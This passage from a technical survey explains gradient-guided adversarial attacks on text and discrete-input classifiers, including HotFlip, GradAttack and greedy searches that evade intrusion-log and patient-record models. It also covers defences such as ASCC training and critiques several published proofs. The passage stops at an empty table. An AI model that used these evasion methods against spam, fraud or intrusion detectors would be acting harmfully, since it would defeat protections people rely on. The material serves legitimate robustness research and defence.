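$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_a}=(e_c-e_a)\cdot g .$$

The derivative for $c$ alone estimates the effect of adding $c$ to a position without removing $a$. Subtracting the derivative for $a$, which is $e_a\cdot g$, gives the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $c$. This term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so an attacker can omit it when ranking replacements for that position, but not when comparing positions.

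The three payment cards from the first section have embeddings $(0.2,\,0.9)$ for debit, $(0.5,\,0.4)$ for credit and $(-1.0,\,0.3)$ for prepaid. Suppose the current card is credit and the gradient at its embedding is $g=(-1,\,1)$. The derivatives for debit, credit and prepaid are then 0.7, −0.1 and 1.3, so the estimated gain is 0.8 for switching to debit and 1.4 for switching to prepaid.

A forward pass, which is an ordinary evaluation of the classifier, gives the loss. One backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients in training, then gives $g$ at every position of the text. After that, scoring each possible replacement takes only a dot product.

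### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. Each character is a categorical feature whose values are the symbols of an alphabet. HotFlip computes the estimated gain for every symbol at every position and picks the swap with the largest. For a news item of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, it ranks 13,800 possible swaps after one forward and one backward pass. An attacker without gradients would need 13,800 forward passes to rank them.

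HotFlip handles insertions and deletions the same way, as several swaps in a row. To turn "cat" into "chat", the attacker changes the second character from a to h, the third from t to a, and the empty fourth slot to t. HotFlip adds up the three estimated gains. A sum over many swaps tends to be larger than a single gain, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each total by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the change in the indicators when $N$ characters change. The divisor is 1.41 for the swap from "cat" to "cot" and 2.45 for the insertion.

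One change is often not enough, and the best first change may not belong to the best pair. HotFlip handles this with a beam search, which keeps several partly finished attacks in play:

1. Estimate the gain of every single change to the original text and keep the $w$ best altered texts.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each of these, and estimate the gain of every possible next change.
3. Score each extended attack by the sum of its estimated gains, each taken from the text as it stood at that step, and keep the $w$ best.
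4. Repeat until the budget of $r$ changes runs out.

The search needs about $wr$ forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 changes, the 200-character item takes about 200 of each. A beam search that tests every change exactly would take about 2.8 million forward passes. Because the gradient-based search adds up estimated scores, its errors can build up.

The main target was a network trained on 120,000 news items in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The attacker could alter up to 10 per cent of the characters, and only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, so "good" could not become "food". A beam search of width 10 fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the items, even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, the search altered 4.18 per cent of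 the characters on average. About 80 per cent of its changes were swaps, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. The changes affected human readers far less, lowering their median accuracy from 87.49 per cent on clean items to 85.71 per cent on altered ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the weakness to how such a network represents words. It builds a vector for any string of characters, including misspellings, so one wrong letter can move a word close to an unrelated one. When "Alps" was changed to "llps", the nearest word was "lips". Because of the vocabulary rule, every altered word is also a misspelling, which a spelling checker run before the classifier could often catch.

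Because the estimate takes little compute, it also made adversarial training practical. For each training text, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran one backward pass and made the top-ranked swaps all at once, changing up to 20 per cent of the characters. They then attacked the trained networks with the slower beam search, using only swaps.

| Training | Error on clean text (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
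|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| random character changes | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| noise added to the embeddings | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65 | 69.32 |

HotFlip training gave the best result in both columns, but the classifier was still very vulnerable, since the attack succeeded seven times out of ten. The attack used in training was weaker than the one used in the test, and it estimated the combined effect of the swaps by adding their individual effects.

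The results were very different for words: HotFlip found only 41 successful attacks with one or two changed words against a network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. That was 2 per cent of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. The number was low mostly because of the rules for replacing words. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original and a very similar embedding (cosine similarity above 0.8), and common function words were excluded. Without such rules the attack would be trivial, since changing "good" to "bad" should change the label.

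### Where the estimate goes wrong

An attack that uses the gradient to choose a replacement word can choose the wrong one, even with one-dimensional embeddings. Suppose three words have the embeddings 0, 1 and 3, the input contains the first word, and the loss at embedding $e$ is $2e-e^2$. The slope at $e=0$ is 2, so the linear estimate is that the loss rises by 2 with the second word and by 6 with the third. The loss actually rises by 1 with the second word and falls by 3 with the third.

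| Replacement | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| $e=1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $e=3$ | 6 | −3 |

The estimated gain is much larger for the second replacement, but that replacement makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. The errors are 1 and 9, the squares of the distances. Large estimated gains tend to come from distant embeddings, where these errors are largest.

The estimate can also miss a good change. With the same embeddings and the loss $\max(0,\,e-2)$, the slope at 0 is zero, so both replacements have an estimated gain of zero, but the true gain from $e=3$ is 1. Networks built from ReLU units have many such flat regions and corners, which Lei and colleagues list among the reasons that attacks relying on the gradient alone do poorly.

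The usual remedy is to use the ranking to choose a shortlist, then compute the true loss for each candidate. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of robustness in language models, shortlists the 50 replacements with the largest estimated gains and makes a change only if the true loss rises. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, do the same with the top 100 when attacking search models. In the one-dimensional example, a shortlist of two would be enough to find the replacement that works. However, a shortlist misses good replacements that the gradient ranks near the bottom.

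### How well the ranking predicts the truth

An attacker can use the gradient to choose which word to change and what to change it to. Recent work on text classifiers gives fairly good support for the first use. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) ranks the words of attacked texts to find the ones an attacker has altered. Gradient-based rankings worked better than random rankings or rankings based on attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word counts for another in a language model), although attention sometimes came close when the attack had changed only characters. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests against five attacks, and the one that ranks words by gradient had the highest success rate on both datasets. It was also the only white-box attack and chose its substitutes differently from some of the others, so the ranking may not fully explain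 its success.

The closest measurement of how well the gradient ranks replacements comes from a language model rather than a classifier. The same estimate guides many searches over language-model prompts. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used it to look for short texts that strongly activate chosen directions inside the model Gemma 2 2B, and checked its ranking against the true effect of each replacement. Among replacements drawn from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, one near the top was hardly more likely to help than one several hundred places down. But when a top-ranked replacement did help, it often helped a great deal, so the first ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

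Cardoso and colleagues also drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, and among these, the ones the gradient ranked higher were more often improvements. So the gradient seems to work as a coarse filter over the full vocabulary but to be a poor guide within the shortlist, apart from a few excellent candidates at the top. It also consistently undervalued some helpful replacements, mostly punctuation and formatting.

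*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in a search for pairs of words with similar internal representations. Choosing the words with the steepest predicted improvement did not reliably improve the result, which the study compares to taking steps that are too long. It therefore excluded words whose predicted improvement exceeded a limit, and lowered the limit whenever a step failed. In the one-dimensional example, a limit of 5 would exclude the harmful replacement and keep the good one. This rule discards the candidates that look best because the estimate is only reliable over short distances.

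Using the gradient is also not always worth the extra time. *P(Yes)* (2026) compared moves chosen by gradient with random moves in searches over candidate answers that a language model scores. The gradient-chosen moves did better on some combinations of model and test set and worse on others, and using them took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. These results come from different models and different objectives, so they don't establish how good the gradient's ranking is for, say, a spam filter. But they make an attack that never checks the true loss hard to justify.

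### Moving freely and snapping to the nearest word

A different approach ignores the vocabulary at first and treats the embeddings like pixels. The attacker moves them in a direction that raises the loss, then replaces each altered vector with the embedding of the nearest real word. This lets the attacker use any method for attacking images, but the replacement can undo the increase in loss.

Some algebra shows what the last step does. If the attacker moves from $e_a$ along the gradient to the point $e_a+t g$, the squared distance from there to a word $c$ is

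$$\lVert e_c-e_a\rVert^2-2t\,(e_c-e_a)\cdot g+t^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every word. The nearest word is therefore the one with the largest value of

$$(e_c-e_a)\cdot g\;-\;\frac{\lVert e_c-e_a\rVert^2}{2t},$$

which is HotFlip's estimate minus a penalty for distance. The original word always scores zero. With a short step the penalty is so heavy that every other word scores below zero, and the attacker gets the original text back. In the card example, a step of $t=0.1$ leads back to credit, steps between about 0.21 and 1.6 lead to debit, and longer ones to prepaid. It is the same problem that rounding caused for malware indicators.

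Perturbing the embeddings of a text can leave the nearest token to each one unchanged. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbs embeddings while training language models, then looks up the nearest token (a word or piece of a word) to each altered vector. The share of tokens that changed was zero on every task, although the perturbations substantially altered the model's internal representations.

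A penalty for distance is reasonable in itself, because the error of the estimate grows with distance. In the one-dimensional example, $t=0.5$ gives the two replacements scores of 1 and −3, exactly their true gains, because the loss curves downwards at the matching rate. A real loss curves differently in different directions, so the word nearest to the point reached by the gradient step can be worse than no attack. Suppose the loss is $x-4y^2$ and the original word lies at $(0,0)$. A step of length 1 along the gradient reaches $(1,0)$, where the loss has risen from 0 to 1. If the word nearest to that point lies at $(0.9,\,0.6)$, the loss there is $0.9-1.44=-0.54$, which is lower than at the original word.

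*TextBugger* (2018) tested two image attacks with this last step on three kinds of classifier and two sets of film reviews. The image attacks succeeded on 24 to 41 per cent of the texts, and TextBugger's white-box attack succeeded on 80 to 95 per cent. TextBugger uses gradients to pick important words, then tries several changes to each. The comparison somewhat favours TextBugger because it can also misspell words or split them with a space, which the other two attacks cannot.

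Another complaint, made in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), is that snapping replaces every word with a neighbour and produces word salad. In TextBugger's tests, however, the two snapping attacks altered only 3 to 11 per cent of the words, so most words must have snapped back to themselves. The amount of text that changes depends on the length of the step.

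*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts each perturbation of a word's embedding to directions that lead towards other words. It then finds the largest perturbation in the text and replaces only that word. In one example, changing "this" to "that" changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. Unrestricted perturbations rarely led to a real text that fooled the classifier.

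### ASCC: training on mixtures of synonyms

In adversarial training, a defender can use attacked inputs that are not real texts, as long as learning to resist them also helps against attacked texts that are real. The noise that Ebrahimi and colleagues compared with HotFlip produces such inputs. It fills a ball around each embedding, which is a poor match for a list of synonyms because a small ball leaves some of them out and a large one includes a lot of space that contains none.

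Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, use the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings instead, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three synonyms it is the triangle between them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average,

$$\hat v_i=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,$$

where $e_{i1},e_{i2},\dots$ are the embeddings of the words allowed at position $i$, including the original. The weights are relaxed presence indicators. To keep them within their limits, Dong and colleagues compute them with a softmax, $w_{ij}=\exp(u_{ij})/\sum_k\exp(u_{ik})$, and let the attack adjust the unrestricted numbers $u_{ij}$ by gradient steps.

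Most points in the hull are blends that match no word. The method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination or ASCC, discourages them with a penalty on the entropy of the weights, $H(w_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$. The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and 0.69 for an even mixture of two. (Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which adds random noise before the softmax, is another way to get weights close to a single choice.) Training then solves

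$$\min_{\theta,\,e}\ \text{average of}\ \Big[-\log p(y\mid v)+\max_{w}\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid v)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid\hat v)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i)\Big)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the text, $\theta$ stands for the network's other weights, and KL is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct labels on the original text, and the KL term punishes predictions that change under attack. The inner search takes only 10 gradient steps. For comparison, the average film review in the data allows about $6^{108}$ combinations of synonyms.

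Dong and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 film reviews with two attacks. The genetic attack evolves increasingly effective altered texts over 40 generations, and PWWS replaces words greedily in order of importance. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network, which reads the review word by word.

| Training | No attack | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
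| noise in a ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| HotFlip-style replacements | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

At the setting Dong and colleagues chose, the entropy penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS on the same reviews from 61.6 to 75.7 per cent. (A convolutional network looks at short runs of words.) A very strong penalty, however, makes the attack used in training too weak, because the weights can hardly move away from a single word. On BERT, a much larger pretrained model, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4 to 70.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2 to 77.5 per cent.

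Much of the protection comes from the embeddings. The blend $\hat v_i$ contains the embedding of every synonym, so each training step adjusts all of them together. Dong and colleagues froze the trained embeddings and trained a new recurrent network on top in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for a network with standard embeddings.

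ASCC depends on a list of synonyms, and assumes that the defender knows which words an attacker may substitute for each word and that no substitution changes the correct label. Dong and colleagues took the list from earlier work and used it for both training and testing. The training offers no particular protection against a word missing from the list, unless that word happens to fall between other synonyms and so lies inside the hull. A false synonym teaches the classifier to ignore a difference that matters. The accuracies were measured under two attacks, so a better search over the same synonyms might still succeed. A cruder defence merges all words linked by synonymy into one, which guarantees that substituting synonyms does not change the output. But chains of synonyms then group words with different meanings, and accuracy on the reviews was 71.3 per cent with or without an attack.

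### Using the gradient only to choose the words

Lei and colleagues built their attack around the division of labour that the measurements suggest. The gradient decides which words to change, and exact evaluations decide what to change them to. Later papers call the attack GradAttack. It works on a text in which each word has a list of permitted paraphrases:

1. Compute the gradient of the wrong label's probability with respect to each word's embedding, and take the length of that gradient as the word's score.
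2. Pick the five words with the highest scores.
3. Form every combination of paraphrases for these five, including those that leave some of them unchanged, and evaluate the classifier on each.
4. Keep the best combination. Stop if the wrong label's probability has passed 0.7 or the budget has run out; otherwise start again.

Testing combinations lets the attack find pairs of changes that work only together, provided both words are among the five. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly, from $4^5=1{,}024$ with three paraphrases per word to over a million with 15, the most that Lei and colleagues allow. Filters for meaning and grammar shorten the lists of paraphrases beforehand. The length of the gradient is also an imperfect score, since it measures how sensitive the classifier is to a word in the steepest direction, and the word's paraphrases may all lie in other directions.

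Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional network. Each search used the same paraphrases and could change up to 20 per cent of the words. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Data | Exact testing, one word at a time | Gradient alone | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| fake and real news | 28.4 | 12.8 | 45.4 |
| spam and ordinary email | 24.9 | 3.4 | 45.3 |
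| Yelp reviews | 45.0 | 9.1 | 55.9 |

Choosing the replacements by gradient alone was the fastest method and by far the weakest. The combined attack took a fifth to a third as long as exact testing and beat it on all three datasets. Part of that lead comes from the unusual use of dropout during the attack, which switched off some of the classifier's units at random and made its output noisy. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of changing a single word, while the effect of five changes at once is easier to detect.

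The full attack paraphrases whole sentences first, then single words. The classification of one Yelp review changed from positive to negative after a sentence about "pricing" became one about "price", with some rewording around it. On the news data, the attack reduced the accuracy of a recurrent network with 512 hidden units from 93.3 to 16.5 per cent. Retraining with attacked versions of a fifth of the training texts raised accuracy under attack to only 32.7 per cent.

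### When changing one word at a time is nearly optimal

The first section defined $F(S)$ as the highest wrong-label score an attacker can reach by changing only the features in a set $S$. Lei and colleagues ask when a greedy search for $S$ comes close to the best possible set. It does so if $F$ is submodular, which means that adding a feature to a set never raises $F$ by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. For example, if changing "nice" alone raises the score by 0.2, changing it after other words have changed can raise the score by at most 0.2. Greedy search then achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible gain. The guarantee is weaker for functions that are only approximately submodular, which are called weakly submodular.

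Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of network. The first is a simplified convolutional network that cuts the text into non-overlapping windows. Each filter computes a number for every window and keeps the largest, and the output is a weighted sum of these maxima. The theorem requires that the weights are non-negative and that no permitted replacement lowers any filter's value. Taking a maximum then produces diminishing returns, which a negative weight would prevent. For example, once one word has raised a filter's value to 5, another word that would have raised it to 4 adds nothing.

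The argument is sound when each word has one possible replacement, but the theorem as stated is too strong when a word can have several. In one small counterexample, three filters all start at 0 and the output is the sum of their maxima. One of the first word's two replacements raises filters 1 and 2 to 1, and the other raises only filter 3 to 1. The second word's replacement raises filter 1 to 1, and the third word's raises filter 2 to 1.

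| Words the attacker may change | Best output |
|---|---|
| first | 2 |
| first and second | 2 |
| first and third | 2 |
| all three | 3 |

Letting the attacker also change the second word gains nothing when the attacker could previously change only the first, but gains 1 when the attacker could already change the first and third. The returns increase because the attacker can now switch the first word to its other replacement. The proof does not account for this switch when it takes the best replacement separately on each side of an inequality.

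The second kind is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, $h_t=\phi(w h_{t-1}+m\cdot v_{t-1}+b)$, with a positive $w$, a positive output weight, and a function $\phi$ that never decreases and is concave, meaning that it flattens out as its input grows. Each word affects the memory only through $m\cdot v$, so even when several words are replaced, the best replacement for each is the one with the largest $m\cdot v$, regardless of the others. The conditions on $\phi$ are strict, though. ReLU is convex, and the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent are concave only for positive inputs.

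Neither theorem covers the classifiers that Lei and colleagues attacked. The recurrent classifier had 512 memory units rather than the single unit the theorem requires, and ordinary training does not prevent a convolutional network's output weights from becoming negative.

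## Intrusion logs and patient records: greedy search with a guarantee

Lei and colleagues' guarantee for greedy search covers only networks that few people would train. In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) look for a guarantee that covers ordinary networks. They require the attack problem to be only close to submodular, and they measure how close it is with the submodularity ratio. They then test several greedy searches on network intrusion logs and medical records.

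### Scoring a set of allowed changes

A change here is one edit to the input. The attacker replaces a log entry with a particular other entry, or adds or removes one diagnosis code in one visit. Take a set $S$ of such changes and let the attacker make all, some or none of them. If $x_T$ is the input after the changes in $T$, the value of $S$ is the best rise in the wrong label's score that any part of $S$ can produce:

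$$g(S)=\max_{T\subseteq S} f_{y'}(x_T)-f_{y'}(x).$$

This is close to the function $F(S)$ of the first section, except that each member of $S$ now specifies both a feature and its new value. Earlier, $S$ listed only the features the attacker could alter.

The definition takes a maximum over subsets because changes can interfere with each other. Suppose that replacing the third log entry raises the score by 0.3, replacing the eighth raises it by 0.2, and replacing both lowers it by 0.1. An attacker allowed to replace both will replace only the third, so $g$ is 0.3 for the pair. $g$ therefore never decreases as $S$ grows, and the search can drop an earlier choice when it finds a better combination.

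Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the change that raises $g$ the most, until the set has $K$ members. When the set has $t$ members, the attacker has to try each new candidate with every subset of them. This makes $2^t$ combinations per candidate, a number that doubles with each added member. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) give the same doubling in their query count in *AdvCat*. The table applies this count to the two datasets, with 22,040 possible substitutions in an intrusion log and up to 826,000 possible flips in a patient record.

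| Steps of FSGS | Evaluations, intrusion log | Evaluations, patient record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,040 | 826,000 |
| 2 | 66,000 | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 683,000 | 25.6 million |
| 10 | 22.5 million | 845 million |

Five steps on an intrusion log still take far less computation than checking all $2.5\times10^{19}$ candidates in an exhaustive search. But an attacker who has to repeat them for thousands of inputs will want something faster.

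### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio for a problem in statistics, choosing a few variables out of many that together best predict another one. Greedy selection worked well in practice there, even on data where the existing theory gave no reason to expect it. Their ratio compares the gains from adding several items one at a time with the gain from adding them all together. For the attack problem it is

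$$\gamma=\min_{L,\,A}\;\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\big[g(L\cup\{a\})-g(L)\big]}{g(L\cup A)-g(L)} ,$$

where $L$ is any part of the set that greedy search ends up with and $A$ is any set of at most $K$ further changes. If two changes gain 0.1 each on their own and 0.4 together, the ratio for that pair is 0.5. The minimum picks out the worst case over all such sets.

When $A$ contains one change, the numerator and denominator are equal, so $\gamma$ can't be above 1. Das and Kempe note that a function is submodular exactly when the ratio is at least 1 for every starting set and size. Functions with values between 0 and 1 are weakly submodular.

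The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let $B$ be the gap between the best possible gain with $K$ changes, $g_{\text{OPT}}$, and the gain that greedy search has reached so far. The changes of the best attack that greedy search hasn't yet chosen number at most $K$, and adding them all would close the gap. By the definition of $\gamma$, their separate gains add up to at least $\gamma B$, so at least one of them gains $\gamma B/K$ or more. Greedy search takes the best change available, which is at least as good as that one. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most $1-\gamma/K$. After $K$ steps, at most a fraction $(1-\gamma/K)^K\le e^{-\gamma}$ of it remains, so

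$$g_{\text{FSGS}}\;\ge\;(1-e^{-\gamma})\,g_{\text{OPT}} .$$

Wang and colleagues take this result from *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016), which also analyses a simpler method that measures every change once, on the unaltered input, and makes the $K$ best. The table gives both guarantees as shares of the best possible gain, with the second calculated for a budget of five changes.

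| $\gamma$ | Greedy search | Five best single changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2% |

These guarantees are lower bounds, and greedy search will often do much better. Elenberg and colleagues show that taking more steps improves the guarantee, with $r$ steps reaching at least $1-e^{-\gamma r/K}$ of the best gain from $K$ changes. At $\gamma=0.1$, an attacker would need 50 steps to guarantee 63 per cent of the gain from the best five changes, and $\gamma$ may fall as the set of changes grows.

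### A pair that greedy search misses

Suppose that an attacker can choose among three changes and has a budget of two.

| Allowed changes | $g$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 |

Greedy search takes change 3 first, because it adds 0.10 and each of the others adds only 0.05. Adding either of the others then brings the total to 0.15 and uses up the budget. The best attack, changes 1 and 2, would have reached 0.80. Greedy search misses it because each of those changes adds less than change 3 unless the other has already been made. The same would happen with a card type and a merchant country that are suspicious only in combination.

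If adding change 3 to the good pair makes no difference, the lowest ratio in this example is $(0.05+0.05)/0.80=0.125$, which comes from starting with nothing and adding changes 1 and 2. Greedy search is then guaranteed at least 11.8 per cent of the best gain, or 0.094, and it achieves 0.15, or 19 per cent. An attacker who needed a gain of 0.5 to flip the label would still fail with greedy search, even though a successful attack exists.

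The search would succeed with one more step. With all three changes in the set, $g$ is 0.80, because the attacker may leave out change 3. The algorithm in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* stops when the set has $K$ members. The version in *AdvCat* counts only the changes the attack actually makes, so it would take a third step and end with changes 1 and 2, which is within the budget.

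### From a smooth classifier to a high ratio

The guarantee is useful only if $\gamma$ isn't tiny, and computing $\gamma$ directly would mean checking every pair of sets in its definition. Wang and colleagues therefore try to bound it using the smoothness of the classifier's score.

A score for two changes shows why smoothness should matter:

$$f=a\,b_1+a\,b_2+c\,b_1b_2 .$$

Each change alone gains $a$, and the two together gain $2a+c$. For positive $a$ and $c$, the ratio is $2a/(2a+c)$. The bad pair above has $a=0.05$ and $c=0.7$. The slope in the direction of $b_2$ is $a+c\,b_1$, so switching on $b_1$ changes that slope by $c$. If a score is smooth, its slopes change little from one input to the next, which keeps $c$ small and the ratio close to 1.

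To make this precise, Elenberg and colleagues use two numbers, $m$ and $M$, that limit how far the score can stray from its linear estimate when the input moves by $d$:

$$-\frac{M}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2\;\le\; f(b+d)-f(b)-\nabla f(b)\cdot d\;\le\;-\frac{m}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2 .$$

A small $M$ means that the score can't fall far below the estimate. A positive $m$ means that the score always stays below it, as a dome stays below a flat board that rests on it, and such a score is strongly concave. For these functions they prove that $\gamma\ge m/M$. Wang and colleagues use the same bound for positive $m$ and add one for the more realistic case in which $m$ is zero or negative:

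$$\gamma\ge\frac{1}{2\psi M},\qquad \psi=1+\frac{K^2|m|}{2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

But the proof by Elenberg and colleagues is for coefficients that can take any real value, which indicators can't, and neither bound holds for indicators. For example, the score above is nearly linear when $a=0.1$ and $c=0.01$. It then has $M=0.01$, $m=-0.01$ and $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=0.02$, so $\psi=2$ and the second bound gives $\gamma\ge 25$. The true ratio is $0.2/0.21=0.95$, and no ratio can be above 1.

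The original proof relies on a step that an indicator may not be able to take. In that proof, adding one item gains at least its squared slope divided by $2M$, because the coefficient can move by the ideal amount, the slope divided by $M$. In this example the ideal amount is 10, but an indicator can only move by 1, so the actual gain from one change is 0.1 instead of the predicted minimum of 0.5.

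The bound for concave scores fails as well. Consider

$$f=b_1b_2+(b_1-b_1^2)+(b_2-b_2^2).$$

It is strongly concave with $m=1$ and $M=3$, so $\gamma$ should be at least $1/3$. But on real inputs the two bracketed terms are zero, like the added term in the convex score of the first section, leaving only $b_1b_2$. Either change alone gains nothing, but making both gains 1, so $\gamma$ is 0.

The example also contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that a positive $m$ makes the attack problem submodular. Elenberg and colleagues point out that $m/M$ is never above 1, so their method can't prove submodularity even in its original setting. Wang and colleagues' separate bound for recurrent networks is also flawed because, for a fixed gradient, it rises with the square of the number of changes. $\gamma$ can't rise as $K$ grows, since the minimum is then taken over more sets.

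None of this touches the guarantee in terms of $\gamma$, which holds for any function $g$ that starts at zero and never decreases. What fails is the route from curvature to $\gamma$. Orsini and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, later gave a different bound. For scores that rise above their linear estimate, it is

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert+mK/2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert+MK/2},$$

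where $m$ and $M$ now limit the size of the estimate's error, $m$ for single changes and $M$ for up to $K$ at once. There is no free step length in this formula. It gives 0.93 for the nearly linear score, whose true ratio is 0.95, and 0.09 for the bad pair, whose true ratio is 0.125. So the intuition that smoother scores have higher ratios seems right, although the 2020 theorem doesn't establish it. Wang and colleagues report no value of $\gamma$ for any network they trained.

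### Shortlisting with the indicator gradient

Their faster search, OMPGS, takes its initials from orthogonal matching pursuit, a method for approximating a signal with a few components from a large collection. At each step, that method picks the component best aligned with the part of the signal still unexplained. For a general function, the gradient takes the place of the unexplained part. OMPGS adds one change per step:

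1. For each subset of the changes chosen so far, make those changes and compute the gradient with respect to all the indicators.
2. Shortlist the $k'$ candidates whose derivatives are largest in size.
3. Evaluate the classifier on each shortlisted candidate and keep the best one for that subset.
4. Compare the winners from all the subsets and add the one that gives the largest $g$.

OMPGS still goes through the subsets, so its work still doubles at every step, but it evaluates only $k'$ candidates for each subset instead of all of them. Five steps with a shortlist of 10 take 31 gradient calculations and 310 evaluations, compared with 683,000 evaluations for FSGS on an intrusion log. OMPGS adds one change at a time, whereas GradAttack, the attack by Lei and colleagues, tests combinations of shortlisted candidates. OMPGS would therefore miss the pair in the three-change example, as FSGS does.

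Ranking by size is an awkward choice for indicators because it ignores the sign of the derivative. In regression, a variable with a large negative slope is useful because its coefficient can be negative. But an absent diagnosis code can only be switched on, so a large negative derivative makes it one of the worst candidates. If the code is already present, a negative derivative is useful because removing the code raises the score. A substitution in a log needs the difference between two derivatives, as in HotFlip. Ranking by size alone can therefore fill the shortlist with changes that lower the score. Step 3 rejects them, but they take up places that better candidates could have had.

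Wang and colleagues also state that OMPGS is guaranteed a share $1-e^{m/M}$ of the best gain, but this is negative for positive $m$ and so is no guarantee. The corresponding theorem by Elenberg and colleagues has $1-e^{-m/M}$, so the paper is evidently missing a minus sign. Restoring it doesn't fully repair the guarantee, because the theorem depends on the same step lengths as the bounds on $\gamma$. In practice, the support for OMPGS comes from experiments.

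### The intrusion logs and the patient records

The intrusion data, often called IPS after the intrusion prevention systems that record them, contain 29,641 sequences of attack events from one day on 242,467 computers and other devices. Each sequence has 20 steps, and each step is one of 1,103 possible malicious actions, such as exploiting a flaw in a particular piece of web software. The classifier reads the 20 actions and predicts the next one. It has three labels, one for each of two especially dangerous actions linked to recently discovered vulnerabilities and one for everything else. Security staff could use a correct prediction to block the next action.

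The attack replaces actions in the sequence and succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 21,214 sequences, measured its accuracy on 7,427 and attacked the remaining 1,000. They did not check whether an intrusion would still work after one of its 20 actions was replaced.

The electronic health record (EHR) data cover 7,314 patients with between 4 and 200 visits each. Of these patients, 5,679 were used for training, 1,135 for testing and 500 for the attacks. Each visit has some of 4,130 possible diagnosis codes, and the classifier predicts whether the patient will develop heart failure. The attack adds or removes codes to reverse the prediction. In both datasets, each action or code has an embedding of 70 numbers, fixed in advance.

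All the classifiers are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps from one step to the next. For each dataset Wang and colleagues prepared three:

- a plain LSTM, trained without restrictions;
- a positive LSTM, whose weights have to be positive, as in the networks for which Lei and colleagues proved submodularity;
- a noisy LSTM, in which every weight below −1 gives way to a random positive number.

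The noisy version is meant to be less smooth than the plain one. The positive version is meant to be submodular, but the argument for this fails. It bounds $m$ above and $M$ below by the same quantity, which makes $m/M$ at most 1, but the conclusion requires it to be at least 1. Lei and colleagues' own proof doesn't cover LSTMs either.

| Network | Accuracy, intrusions (%) | AUC, intrusions | Accuracy, patients (%) | AUC, patients |
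|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 96.0 | 0.987 | 93.2 | 0.910 |
| noisy | 96.7 | 0.987 | 92.8 | 0.895 |
| positive | 88.7 | 0.920 | 93.0 | 0.894 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The positive weights lower accuracy by seven points on the intrusion data and hardly at all on the patient data.

### How many changes the searches needed

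An attack counted as successful when the classifier gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.5, or 0.7 in a second round. Every method had 60 seconds per input except FSGS, which had 3,600. The table gives the average number of changes at the 0.5 threshold. The number after each method's name is the size of its shortlist, and "random" is a greedy search that draws its candidates at random.

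| Data and network | FSGS | OMPGS, 2 | OMPGS, 10 | GradAttack, 2 | Random, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
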